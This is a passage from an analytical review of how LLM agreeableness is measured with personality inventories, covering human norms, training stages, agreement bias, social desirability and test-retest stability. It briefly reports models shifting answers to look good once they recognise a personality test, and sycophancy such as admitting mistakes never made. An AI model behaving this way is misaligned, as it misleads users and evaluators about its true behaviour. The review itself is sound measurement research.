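| | BFI-2 agreeableness | HEXACO agreeableness | HEXACO altruism (facet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 3.68 (0.64) | 2.78 (0.63) | 3.97 (0.74) |
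| GPT-3 | 4.29 (+0.95) | 4.47 (+2.68)† | 4.75 (+1.05) |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.67 (−0.02) | 3.35 (+0.90) | 4.75 (+1.05)† |
| GPT-4 | 3.58 (−0.16)† | 4.07 (+2.05)† | 4.88 (+1.23)† |
| GPT-4o | 4.30 (+0.97) | 3.69 (+1.44) | 4.88 (+1.23)† |
| Gemini | 4.17 (+0.77) | 4.22 (+2.29)† | 4.50 (+0.72)† |
| Llama 3 | 4.33 (+1.02) | 4.07 (+2.05) | 4.88 (+1.23)† |
| Mixtral | 4.25 (+0.89) | 4.00 (+1.94) | 5.00 (+1.39) |

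For GPT-4o, the HEXACO z-score is (3.69 − 2.78) / 0.63 = 1.44, which puts it above about 93% of people. Its raw BFI-2 score is higher, but the z-score is only (4.30 − 3.68) / 0.64 = 0.97, because people also score much higher on the BFI-2.

Bodroža and colleagues counted a score as high only if it was more than one standard deviation above the human mean. On BFI-2 agreeableness, the cut-off is 4.32, so Llama 3 with 4.33 counts as high and GPT-4o with 4.30 counts as average. That 0.03 difference is too small to interpret, so reporting z itself is better than sorting models into high and average.

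All seven models are further above the human average on HEXACO agreeableness than on BFI-2 agreeableness. The gap between the two z values is widest for GPT-4, at about 2.2, and narrowest for GPT-4o, at about 0.5. Unstable answers may explain some of the gap for GPT-4, which missed the standard on both scales, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral met the standard on both and still show a gap. The content of the items probably matters too. HEXACO agreeableness is about patience and forgiveness. People do hold grudges and lose their tempers, and the average person in the online sample scored below the midpoint of 3. A chat model has few occasions to do either, so it can deny both without having any unusual concern for others.

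The scales also differ in how far above the human mean a model can score. A perfect score of 5 corresponds to a z-score of 3.52 on HEXACO agreeableness, 2.06 on BFI-2 agreeableness and only 1.39 on altruism. Mixtral gave the most altruistic answer to every altruism item, yet its z-score there is lower than its z-score for HEXACO agreeableness, where it averaged 4.00. This difference in z-scores doesn't show that Mixtral is more patient than altruistic.

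This limit affects any comparison of facets. People tend to describe themselves as caring, so human means are high on the facets closest to harmlessness, and a model can't score far above them. A facet such as flexibility may leave more room. A researcher who reports only z could then conclude that a model is elevated mainly on flexibility, even though it has reached the top of the scale on concern for others. Reporting the raw score and the highest possible z for each facet would expose the problem.

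### How the human sample changes the result

For *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected their own human norm. They recruited 401 people from a panel that represented the United Kingdom by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 365 who passed an attention check and took at least six minutes. These participants averaged 3.24 on agreeableness in the 60-item HEXACO, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The researchers also collected 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, at temperatures between 0 and 1.

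GPT-4 scored 4.05 in this study and 4.07 in the study by Bodroža and colleagues. Its z-score is 1.33 against the British sample, which puts it above about 91% of people, but 2.05 in the earlier table, which puts it above about 98%. Because the model's two scores are so close, nearly all of the difference in z-scores comes from the human samples used for comparison.

*On the Psychology of GPT-4* (Barua, Brase and colleagues, 2024) makes a third kind of comparison, setting GPT-4's HEXACO-100 scores beside a typical human range of 3 to 3.5 rather than the scores of a particular sample. GPT-4 often would not answer, and up to 50 attempts at each temperature produced one completed questionnaire at temperature 0, five at 0.5 and two at 1. Agreeableness averaged 3.88, 3.55 and 4.10 respectively. The researchers described these scores as slightly above the human average but within the normal range.

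The next table converts the scores from all three studies with both norms.

| Model | Source | HEXACO agreeableness | z, online sample | z, British sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Peereboom and colleagues | 3.61 | 1.32 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | Peereboom and colleagues | 4.05 | 2.02 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Peereboom and colleagues | 3.75 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | Bodroža and colleagues | 4.07 | 2.05 | 1.36 |
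| GPT-4o | Bodroža and colleagues | 3.69 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0.5 | Barua and colleagues | 3.55 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 | Barua and colleagues | 4.10 | 2.10 | 1.41 |

Switching from the online norm to the British one lowers every z by about 0.7. Under the one-standard-deviation rule, GPT-4o is unusually agreeable compared with the online sample but not with the British one. Sampling error in the British mean is too small to explain the shift, since its standard error is only 0.61 / √365, or about 0.03. The two groups may differ in agreeableness. The test form may also contribute, because the online sample took the 100-item form and the British sample took the 60-item form, which gives more weight to gentleness and flexibility. Strictly, each norm suits only the models that took the same form.

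A suitable norm therefore comes from people who answered the same items in the same language and on the same answer scale, and whose answers were scored the same way. It should also come from the population named in the conclusion. A researcher who claims that a model is more agreeable than British adults needs something like the British sample, and one who claims that it is more agreeable than a human adviser needs a sample of advisers. Students are convenient but rarely the right group. Bodroža and colleagues note that an earlier study by Li and colleagues, which found higher scores than theirs on socially aversive traits, often used norms from students and other samples outside the general community. For facet scores, the norm must include a mean and standard deviation for each facet, because these cannot be calculated from the domain figures.

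It is safest to collect new human data alongside the model's data, and Peereboom and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions apart from added formatting rules. Even then, interpreting z requires measurement invariance, meaning that the inventory relates to agreeableness in the same way in people and in models. Peereboom and colleagues doubt that it does and present the comparison of means as an example of what goes wrong when researchers don't check.

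The standard deviation in the formula must be the human one. GPT-4 Turbo's repeated answers varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Dividing by that figure would turn a z of 0.84 into 4.25, but the increase would reflect the consistency of the model's answers, not a larger difference from people. Significance tests can mislead in a similar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the British sample at p < .001 because 399 sets of answers give a very precise estimate of its average, but its z of 0.61 is well within the ordinary human range.

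### One model, several scores

Human norms apply less well to a questionnaire when its items are reworded. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, worried that models had seen the published questionnaires during training. They had GPT-4o rewrite every item, checked that the new wording was close in meaning to the original, and gave five inventories to five models in random order, in batches of ten items. Any z-score based on human norms would therefore be approximate for these results.

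| Model | HEXACO agreeableness | BFI agreeableness | IPIP-NEO-60 agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Every model scores about a point lower on agreeableness in the HEXACO than in the IPIP-NEO-60. Much of this gap may come from the inventories, whose agreeableness domains cover different things. In the norms that Bodroža and colleagues used, people also score 0.9 lower on HEXACO agreeableness than on a Big Five version. Bhandari and colleagues treat the inventories as measures of the same five traits, which makes the gap look like inconsistency. A score of "4.4 out of 5 on agreeableness" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the inventory.

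GPT-4's HEXACO score of 3.3 is harder to explain. The other three studies gave it scores between 3.55 and 4.10, so scores for models called GPT-4 span 0.8 points, more than the standard deviation among people. Compared with the British norm, GPT-4 could be almost exactly average or more agreeable than about nine people in ten, depending on the study. The studies used different prompts, temperatures and item wordings, and probably different versions of GPT-4. The published means don't show which of these differences mattered most.

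Facet scores would help here, since a change in patience alone would mean something different from a change in all four HEXACO facets. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses ten items for each of four IPIP facets (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy), but the model rates how well each item describes one of 275 invented characters, so the scores describe those characters rather than the assistant.

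### The untuned model as a baseline

Comparing a tuned model with its untuned version can show what training changed, which a comparison with people cannot. Han and colleagues compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored about half a standard deviation higher on BFI agreeableness (p = .041). They also scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and about 1 lower on neuroticism, so agreeableness changed the least of the three.

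These standard deviations presumably describe the spread of the models' own scores, since the researchers standardized the scores before the analysis. If so, half a standard deviation here can't be compared with a z of 0.5 in the tables above.

The p-value also needs some unpacking. Han and colleagues did not predict agreeableness from tuning. They fitted a logistic regression that works in the other direction and predicts whether a set of answers came from a tuned model:

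log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆

P is the probability that the model is tuned, and the x values are its standardized scores on the Big Five and on self-regulation. The full regression also had terms for the model, the temperature and the prompt. The coefficient for agreeableness was 0.74, so with the other five scores held constant, one standard deviation more agreeableness multiplies the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by e^0.74, or about 2.1. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.03 to 1.44, which is a range from almost no change in the odds to about a fourfold increase.

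This is weak evidence. The regression tested six traits, and a simple correction for six tests would require a p-value below about .008, which openness and neuroticism would meet but agreeableness would not. There were only six pairs of models, although each model supplied 27 sets of answers. Agreeableness was the only one of the six traits whose variability did not fall significantly after tuning. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

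Serapio-García and colleagues found higher agreeableness in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral than in the base versions, on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. For Llama 2, this comparison is hard to interpret because the base models' IPIP-NEO agreeableness scores were essentially noise. Cronbach's alpha for that scale was between .02 and .07 in the three base models and between .85 and .92 in the chat versions.

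A model that picks numbers from 1 to 5 at random will score about 3 on any scale, whichever way the items are keyed. Suppose a base model answers based on the question's content on 40% of prompts, where it would score 4.3, and answers at random on the rest. Its overall score will be 0.4 × 4.3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.52. If tuning only makes it answer every question based on content, the score will rise to 4.3. A researcher would see agreeableness rise by 0.78, even though the model's average score on content-based answers had not changed.

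Neutral answers have the same effect as random ones. *RealBehavior* (2023) reports results for three successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, on the IPIP-NEO-120 and another Big Five scale. Agreeableness rose with each model, and the last had a nearly perfect score. The two earlier models scored lower mainly because they kept choosing the middle option, not because they gave disagreeable answers.

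Not every base model answers at random. In Han and colleagues' base models, higher agreeableness was already associated with higher self-regulation, as it is in people, though the association was stronger after tuning. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, base PaLM, an older Google model with 62 billion parameters, had an alpha of .67 for agreeableness. That is poor for a 60-item scale but far above the Llama 2 figures. Researchers should therefore report the base model's alpha and share of neutral answers before interpreting any difference between it and the tuned model.

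Tuning may change both who appears to be answering and how agreeable that speaker is, and a difference in mean scores combines the two changes. A chat model has learned to speak as an assistant, so the "I" in "I am someone who is compassionate" clearly refers to that assistant, whereas a base model continues text that could have come from anyone.

### Which stage of training raises the score

Han and colleagues group instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO under one term, so their comparison cannot separate them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) looked at the stages one by one in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Their test, TRAIT, covers eight traits with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations instead of self-report. One extraversion question, for example, is about what someone should do when their solitary walks have become social. Two of the four options suit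 a person high in the trait and two suit a person low in it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random choice gives about 50.

The researchers tested two families of models with copies from each stage. These are the agreeableness scores, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

| Base model | Before tuning | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (tuned as Tulu 2) | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
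| Mistral 7B (tuned as Zephyr) | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |

In the Llama family, almost all of the rise in agreeableness came with instruction tuning. With the first prompt wording, which the paper's main text reports, agreeableness rose 22.9 points after instruction tuning and another 0.6 after DPO. With the third wording, it fell 3.0 points after DPO, so the direction of this small change depends on the prompt.

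The results for the Mistral family don't fit any simple account of how tuning affects agreeableness. The base model already scored 73.8 for agreeableness, instruction tuning left the score there, and DPO lowered it by 6.5 points. The base model's score varied by almost 14 points between wordings, so a single drop of this size would be weak evidence of a change. But agreeableness fell after DPO with all three wordings, so the decrease is probably real.

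Other pairs in the study also differ widely. Agreeableness rose by 23 points from Llama 2 7B to its official chat version, by 12 in Gemma 2B, by 11 in OLMo 7B and by 5 in Llama 3 8B. It fell slightly from Mistral 7B to its official instruct version. The largest gains came in models that started near 50, the score for random choice. This fits the idea that part of the gain comes from learning to answer the question at all. A ceiling on scores could produce a similar pattern, but that explanation is less likely here because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored about 86.

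Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the training data. They trained a classifier to label text as high or low in each trait and applied it to both datasets behind Tulu 2. For the instruction data, they subtracted the percentage of examples low in agreeableness from the percentage high in it. For the preference data, they calculated this difference separately for the preferred and rejected answers, then subtracted the rejected answers' figure from the preferred answers' figure. The result was 0.80 for the instruction data and −0.004 for the preference data. The preference pairs therefore gave DPO almost no signal about agreeableness, which would explain why the score barely moved.

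The balance of examples in the instruction data explains the direction of the changes better than their size. The data leaned only slightly towards agreeableness, yet the score rose by 22.9 points. The same data leaned against openness by 31, but openness fell by only 8.2. Something other than the balance of examples must have contributed to the rise in agreeableness.

### Whether RLHF made the models agreeable

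These findings make it plausible that RLHF made chat models agreeable, but they are not enough to show it. The finished models often score higher than people and usually higher than their base models, and raters in some preference datasets favour answers that match the user's views.

In the Llama family tested with TRAIT, instruction tuning was the stage that most clearly raised agreeableness. Results from Google's Flan-PaLM models are consistent with this, because Google tuned them on example answers and not on preference judgments. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the models' median BFI agreeableness was 3.33 at 8 billion parameters, 3.67 at 62 billion and 3.89 at 540 billion. A model can therefore score above the midpoint without RLHF, and scores can rise with size while the type of tuning stays the same. On the IPIP-NEO, however, size made little difference to agreeableness.

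Llama 2's chat models went through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so their higher scores could come from either stage or both. Outsiders have no untuned copy of GPT-4 or GPT-4o to test, so these models' high scores could reflect RLHF, instruction data, pretraining or skill at giving the expected answer.

The studies also don't establish that preference tuning has no effect on agreeableness. The TRAIT comparison covers only two small models and tests DPO, not RLHF. Tulu 2's preference data was balanced on agreeableness, and its judgments came from GPT-4 rather than people. A dataset like the one in which crowdworkers favoured validation by more than ten percentage points might well have changed the score. The studies do support the claim that chat models tend to score higher on agreeableness than their base models, though some of the difference may reflect more coherent answering. In the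 one model family where researchers could follow a clear rise through the training stages, the rise came before preference tuning.

None of these comparisons shows which facets changed, and the same preference data could shift compassion and compliance in opposite directions. A small behavioural study, *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), suggests that tuning can change one tendency without changing another. Jeong compared the base and instruct versions of one Llama 3.1 model on four behavioural scales. Tuning changed the score for compliance, which includes giving up an opinion under pressure, but the score for sociality, or unprompted attention to relationships, stayed about the same. Jeong treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on a single pair of models. Neither scale measures a facet of agreeableness.

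TRAIT could provide a more direct test. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 label every item with a facet, using the six NEO facets for agreeableness. They used the labels only to check that the questions covered each trait evenly, and they reported a single agreeableness score. Rescoring the existing answers by facet would show whether the 23-point rise in the Llama family came mainly from compliance or from tender-mindedness.

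## Checking the answers for agreement bias, social desirability and instability

Rescoring answers by facet is worthwhile only if the answers depend on the content of the items. A chat model can score high on agreeableness because it agrees with most statements, or because it picks whichever answer makes the best impression. Its answers may also change from one day to the next. These problems affect some facets more than others, so measurement error can be mistaken for real differences between facets.

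### Measuring agree bias

Agree bias is mild in people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect in surveys. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in chat models. They used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had already answered online. After flipping the reverse-keyed items in the usual way, they defined a respondent's agree bias as

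a = (average score on positively keyed items) − (average score on reverse-keyed items)

A respondent that answers based on the items' content should have roughly the same average on both sets, so a should be close to 0. A program that answered 5 to everything would have an a of 5 − 1 = 4. In the earlier altruism example, the averages were 4.40 and 4.45, so a was −0.05, which is negligible.

The average agree bias for people was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had 1.5. A bias of 1.5 is very rare in people (p < .005). GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. These models are from 2023, and the figures combine items from all five domains, so they are not specific to agreeableness or any of its facets.

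### What agree bias does to each facet

Suppose the bias raises every raw answer by b points. A positively keyed item then scores b too high and a reverse-keyed item b too low, so a = 2b. If a fraction p of a facet's items is positively keyed, the facet score shifts by

pb − (1 − p)b = b(2p − 1) = a(2p − 1) / 2

Agreement bias does not change the score of a facet with equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items (p = 0.5). With a = 1.5, it lowers the score of a facet with a quarter of its items positively keyed (p = 0.25) by 1.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.375 points.

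The table applies this formula to the agreeableness facets, using the two values of a that Sühr and colleagues found. The HEXACO rows follow Ashton and Lee's scoring key for the 60-item version.

| Inventory | Facet | Positively keyed items | Shift at a = 0.6 | Shift at a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-2 | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | Trust | 3 of 4 | +0.15 | +0.38 |
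| | Altruism, sympathy | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Morality, cooperation, modesty | 0 of 4 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| IPIP-NEO-60 | Trust, altruism, sympathy | 2 of 2 | +0.30 | +0.75 |
| | Morality, cooperation, modesty | 0 of 2 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| HEXACO-60 | Forgivingness | 2 of 2 | +0.30 | +0.75 |
| | Gentleness | 2 of 3 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| | Flexibility | 1 of 3 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| | Patience | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

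The IPIP-NEO-60 is the worst case. If a model would score 4 on both sympathy and cooperation without bias, it scores 4.75 on sympathy and 3.25 on cooperation when a is 1.5. The domain score would not show these errors, because half of the 12 agreeableness items are positively keyed and the errors cancel.

In the HEXACO-60, agreement bias lowers the score for flexibility, the facet that should measure the tendency to give way. Two of the facet's three items describe stubbornness and arguing back, so a model that agrees with every statement could be scored as inflexible.

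The formula assumes that agreement bias can shift every answer by the full b, but chat models often answer near the ends of the scale, where there may not be enough scale left. If a model's unbiased compassion score would be 5 and b = 0.75, its answers to the positively keyed items stay at 5, the top of the scale, while its answers to the reverse-keyed items rise from 1 to 1.75 and score 4.25 after the flip. The facet score falls to about 4.63 even though the facet is balanced, so balanced keying protects a score near the middle of the scale better than a very high one.

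When a facet has both positively keyed and reverse-keyed items but in unequal numbers, the scorer can cancel the agree bias by averaging each kind separately and then taking the mean of the two averages. For trust in the IPIP-NEO-120, this gives the single reverse-keyed item as much weight as the other three together, so the score depends heavily on that item. This correction is not possible for morality, cooperation and modesty, because their items are all reverse-keyed and cannot by themselves separate agree bias from the trait. The scorer would have to estimate a from the other items in the inventory and subtract the shift.

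### Agree bias in newer models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) offer some support for that last correction in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one inventory but less stable between different kinds of test. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary, including models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families. Each model answered all 300 items of the long IPIP-NEO at temperature 0, with a new conversation for every item.

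Meyer and colleagues describe an answer as the sum of the scale's midpoint, a trait component that changes sign with the item's keying, a bias b that doesn't, and noise. Their b is half of Sühr and colleagues' a. To see which component accounts for the differences between respondents, they correlated each respondent's average raw answer to the positively keyed items with the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high answers on one set have low answers on the other, and the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together and ρ is positive. The share of the differences due to bias is then

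π = (1 + ρ) / 2

For agreeableness as a whole, ρ was −.69 among 20,993 people and +.61 among the models. Bias therefore accounted for about 16% of the differences between people and about 80% of the differences between models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but ρ was still +.55 without them.

The agreeableness items of the long IPIP-NEO are nearly balanced, so most of the agreement bias cancels when the scorer averages them. The finding means that little difference in agreeableness remains between the models after the bias cancels, not that 80% of a model's agreeableness score is bias. An unbalanced facet would appear to distinguish the models much better, but largely by how readily they agree with items. That is a serious problem for any study that ranks models by a facet score and compares the ranking with their sycophancy.

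The proprietary models were significantly less biased on agreeableness than the open ones (p = .007), and their median bias matched that of individual people. However, part of the bias in an individual person's answers is noise, and the proprietary models were still more biased than the average person. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the correlation between size and bias was not significant for any domain.

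The bias also leaned towards agreement in some models and towards disagreement in others. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it is related to sycophancy, despite the resemblance, because sycophancy should push every model in the same direction. Since the bias varies between models, researchers cannot use a published value of *a* from one model to correct the scores of another.

Agreement bias can also make a poor scale look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation among a scale's items in the models, compared with −.41 in people. Across the models, scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of .85 to .96, while balanced scales had consistency around zero. Scales with only reverse-keyed items have the same problem, so a high alpha across models on the four cooperation items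 of the IPIP-NEO-120 might only reflect differences in how often the models agree.

### Social desirability

Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability bias. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "Love to help others" and disagrees with "Insult people", as a kind respondent would. Meyer and colleagues point out that in their analysis this bias would count as part of the trait.

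In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) detected social desirability bias by varying how many test items a model saw at once. They used a 100-item IPIP questionnaire that gives one score per domain, and put between 1 and 20 items in each prompt. Every batch started a new conversation, so a model that received one item at a time had little evidence that it was taking a personality test.

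GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 with one item per prompt to 4.41 with twenty. That 0.77-point difference is 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of people. Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion also rose, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Averaged over the five domains, scores changed between one and ten items per prompt by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

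Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models could recognise the test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that an item came from a Big Five survey, its answers moved in the desirable direction even with a single item, by about as much as when it saw five items at once. This is the study's most informative result because a model that sees twenty items might also shift to stay consistent with its earlier answers, but a model that sees only one has no earlier answers to match.

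Neither paraphrasing the items nor changing their order made much difference. Reversing the wording of all the items reduced GPT-4's average shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, while wording them all positively left it at 1.15. Agreement bias may therefore contribute to the shift but cannot explain all of it.

An increase of 1.20 standard deviations is larger than the gap between people and any of the seven models on BFI-2 agreeableness in the earlier comparison. Whether a model looks more agreeable than people could therefore depend on how many items are in a prompt, which is another reason to give one item per conversation. However, people fill in the whole form and know that it is a personality test, so the human norms also contain some desirability bias.

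Nobody has published the corresponding shifts for facets, but they are unlikely to be equal. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of the IPIP statements is in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a test of 100 trait adjectives, each model's ratings correlated .95 with human ratings. "Respect others" received 9.00 and "Am concerned about others" 8.87, but "Am easy to satisfy" received only 6.63. Among the reverse-keyed items, "Cut others to pieces" received 1.00 and "Contradict others" 3.23. A respondent who wants to look good therefore has a stronger reason to claim concern for others than to claim that it never contradicts anyone, so desirability bias should inflate the facets closest to harmlessness more than those closest to giving way.

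### Pairs of equally desirable statements

Okada and colleagues used the ratings to build a questionnaire that makes it hard to look good. It pairs statements from different domains, such as "Respect others" (agreeableness) and "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism). The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate and by how much. The statements in each of the 30 pairs differ by at most 0.18 points in desirability, so desirability gives little reason to prefer either.

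Scoring takes more than adding up choices. In a simple count, every point for one domain is a point lost for another, so no respondent could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues instead assign each statement a value

μ = ±αθ

where θ is the respondent's level on the statement's domain, α is how strongly the statement reflects that domain, and the sign depends on the keying. The difference between the values of the right and left statements, divided by √2, determines how likely each of the seven answers is. Fitting this model to all the answers gives a separate θ for each domain, and these can all be high at once.

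For the test, nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles. Each character answered the same 60 statements twice as ordinary ratings and twice as pairs, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a really good impression. The researchers measured the effect of the second instruction as

d = (average change in θ across characters) / (standard deviation of that change)

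On the ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted towards the desirable end of all five domains, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 remained significant. The drawback was that the paired scores correlated less strongly with the characters' true profiles, though most of the correlations stayed at .50 or above. This may be partly because the paired version collects 30 answers and the ordinary one 60.

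The experiment shows that matched pairs resist faking when the prompt tells a model to fake as a character. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found is slightly different, because their models had received no such instruction. It would be worth repeating the one-item and twenty-item comparison with matched pairs and no characters.

The published version cannot score facets because its 12 agreeableness statements, seven positively keyed and five reverse-keyed, yield a single score. Only two of the 12 are clearly about trust ("Believe that others have good intentions" and "Suspect hidden motives in others"), and few are about concern for others. In principle, the same mathematics would work for facets if each had its own θ and enough statements.

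A facet version would be easier to build by matching each facet with statements from other domains, as Okada and colleagues did when they paired "Am easy to satisfy" with a statement about talking to many people at parties. Pairing a statement about concern for others with one about giving way would force a model to choose between them, but the desirability ratings suggest that few such pairs are equally desirable.

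### Faking or a trained disposition

Psychologists also use scales meant to detect desirability bias, made up of statements that sound admirable but are rarely true of anyone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives an example from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees is probably exaggerating. But in Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test, Claude 1.3 nearly always admitted to mistakes it had not made, so if it agreed with the statement, it would not necessarily be exaggerating. A high score on such a scale can reflect how a model has been trained to behave rather than exaggeration.

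Bodroža and colleagues gave their seven models a similar scale, on which a high score indicates exaggerated warmth, cooperativeness and dutifulness. Only Llama 3 scored more than one standard deviation above the human mean (5.25 against 3.50). The researchers concluded that the models' high scores on prosocial traits could be considered true. This is weak evidence, because the scale is also a self-report and was written to catch exaggeration in people. A moderate score may mean only that some of the statements don't apply to a language model.

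A change between two conditions is more informative than a single high score. If a model had a stable disposition to describe itself as kind, its answers should be much the same whether or not it could recognise the test. GPT-4's score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 when it could, which is evidence against reading the higher figure as a fixed trait. The lower figure may not be more accurate, because GPT-4's other single-item scores were also close to the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.31. GPT-4 may have chosen the middle option for many isolated items because they made little sense for an AI, and begun to answer as a character only when it could recognise the personality test. Comparing the share of neutral answers in the two conditions would help to separate this explanation from social desirability bias.

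"Faking" also implies that the respondent knows a true answer and hides it, and none of these experiments shows that. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers behind the batch experiment, Johannes Eichstaedt suggests that the models encountered this behaviour in their training data and that RLHF then reinforced it. He adds that nobody trained them to answer personality surveys this way. His co-author Aadesh Salecha thinks it is hard to tie the effect to any one stage of training.

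On this account, the desirability shift is a trained disposition to present oneself well rather than to treat people well. Okada and colleagues compare it to sycophancy, which they describe as seeking one particular user's approval, whereas desirability bias follows broad social norms. They did not test the idea. If it is right, removing desirability bias from the scores may also remove part of what makes them predict sycophancy. It is safer to report the scores from both conditions and check which set agrees better with the model's behaviour.

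### Stability between two sittings

Bodroža and colleagues used weighted kappa to measure agreement between each model's answers in its two sittings. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The table gives kappa for each scale and, in brackets, the difference in points between the two scores, calculated from the published standard deviations.

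| Model | BFI-2 agreeableness | HEXACO agreeableness | HEXACO altruism (facet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .93 (0.08) | .38 (0.06) | 1.00 (0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 (0) | .92 (0.07) | .00 (0.50) |
| GPT-4 | .49 (0.50) | .22 (0.37) | .00 (0.25) |
| GPT-4o | .93 (0.25) | .58 (0.50) | .00 (0.25) |
| Gemini | .76 (0.33) | .05 (1.06) | .50 (0) |
| Llama 3 | .92 (0) | .82 (0.25) | .00 (0.25) |
| Mixtral | .92 (0) | .50 (0.88) | undefined (0) |

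BFI-2 agreeableness was quite stable in every model except GPT-4. HEXACO agreeableness was less stable, and Gemini's score moved by 1.06 points in five days, which is more than the standard deviation among people. The researchers suggest this is because HEXACO items describe specific everyday experiences, so a model has to improvise more.

The zeros for altruism look alarming but mean very little. The formula for simple kappa is

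κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4's published mean and standard deviation imply altruism scores of 5.00 in one sitting and 4.75 in the other. After flipping, its four answers must have been 5, 5, 5, 5 in one sitting and were most likely 5, 5, 5, 4 in the other. Three of the four pairs match, so observed agreement is .75. But because one sitting is all fives, randomly reshuffling the answers would also give three matches, so chance agreement is .75 as well. Kappa is then (.75 − .75) / (1 − .75) = 0, and weighting doesn't change this.

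Mixtral answered 5 to all four items both times. Its answers were perfectly consistent, but kappa is undefined because observed and chance agreement are both 1, which makes the formula 0 / 0. GPT-3 scored 4.75 in both sittings, giving the same answer to each item, and its kappa is 1.00. A point or two on a four-item scale separates the best possible coefficient from the worst-looking ones in the column.

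Kappa can also be low when the score barely changes. GPT-3's HEXACO agreeableness score changed by only 0.06 points because changes on individual items largely cancelled out, but its kappa was .38. Llama 3 had a much higher kappa of .82, but its score changed by 0.25 points. Kappa measures the consistency of answers to single items, while a researcher comparing models needs to know how much the score changes. For a facet near the top of the scale, the change in points and the share of items with identical answers are more useful than kappa.

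Facet scores are less stable than domain scores because they average fewer items. If one answer changes by a point, a four-item BFI-2 facet score changes by 0.25, while the 12-item domain score changes by about 0.08. Averaging over repeats reduces this noise. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, each model took the BFI 20 times. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 4.27 on agreeableness, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.32. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected the spread of the scores but hardly changed the averages.

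### Changes of prompt and long conversations

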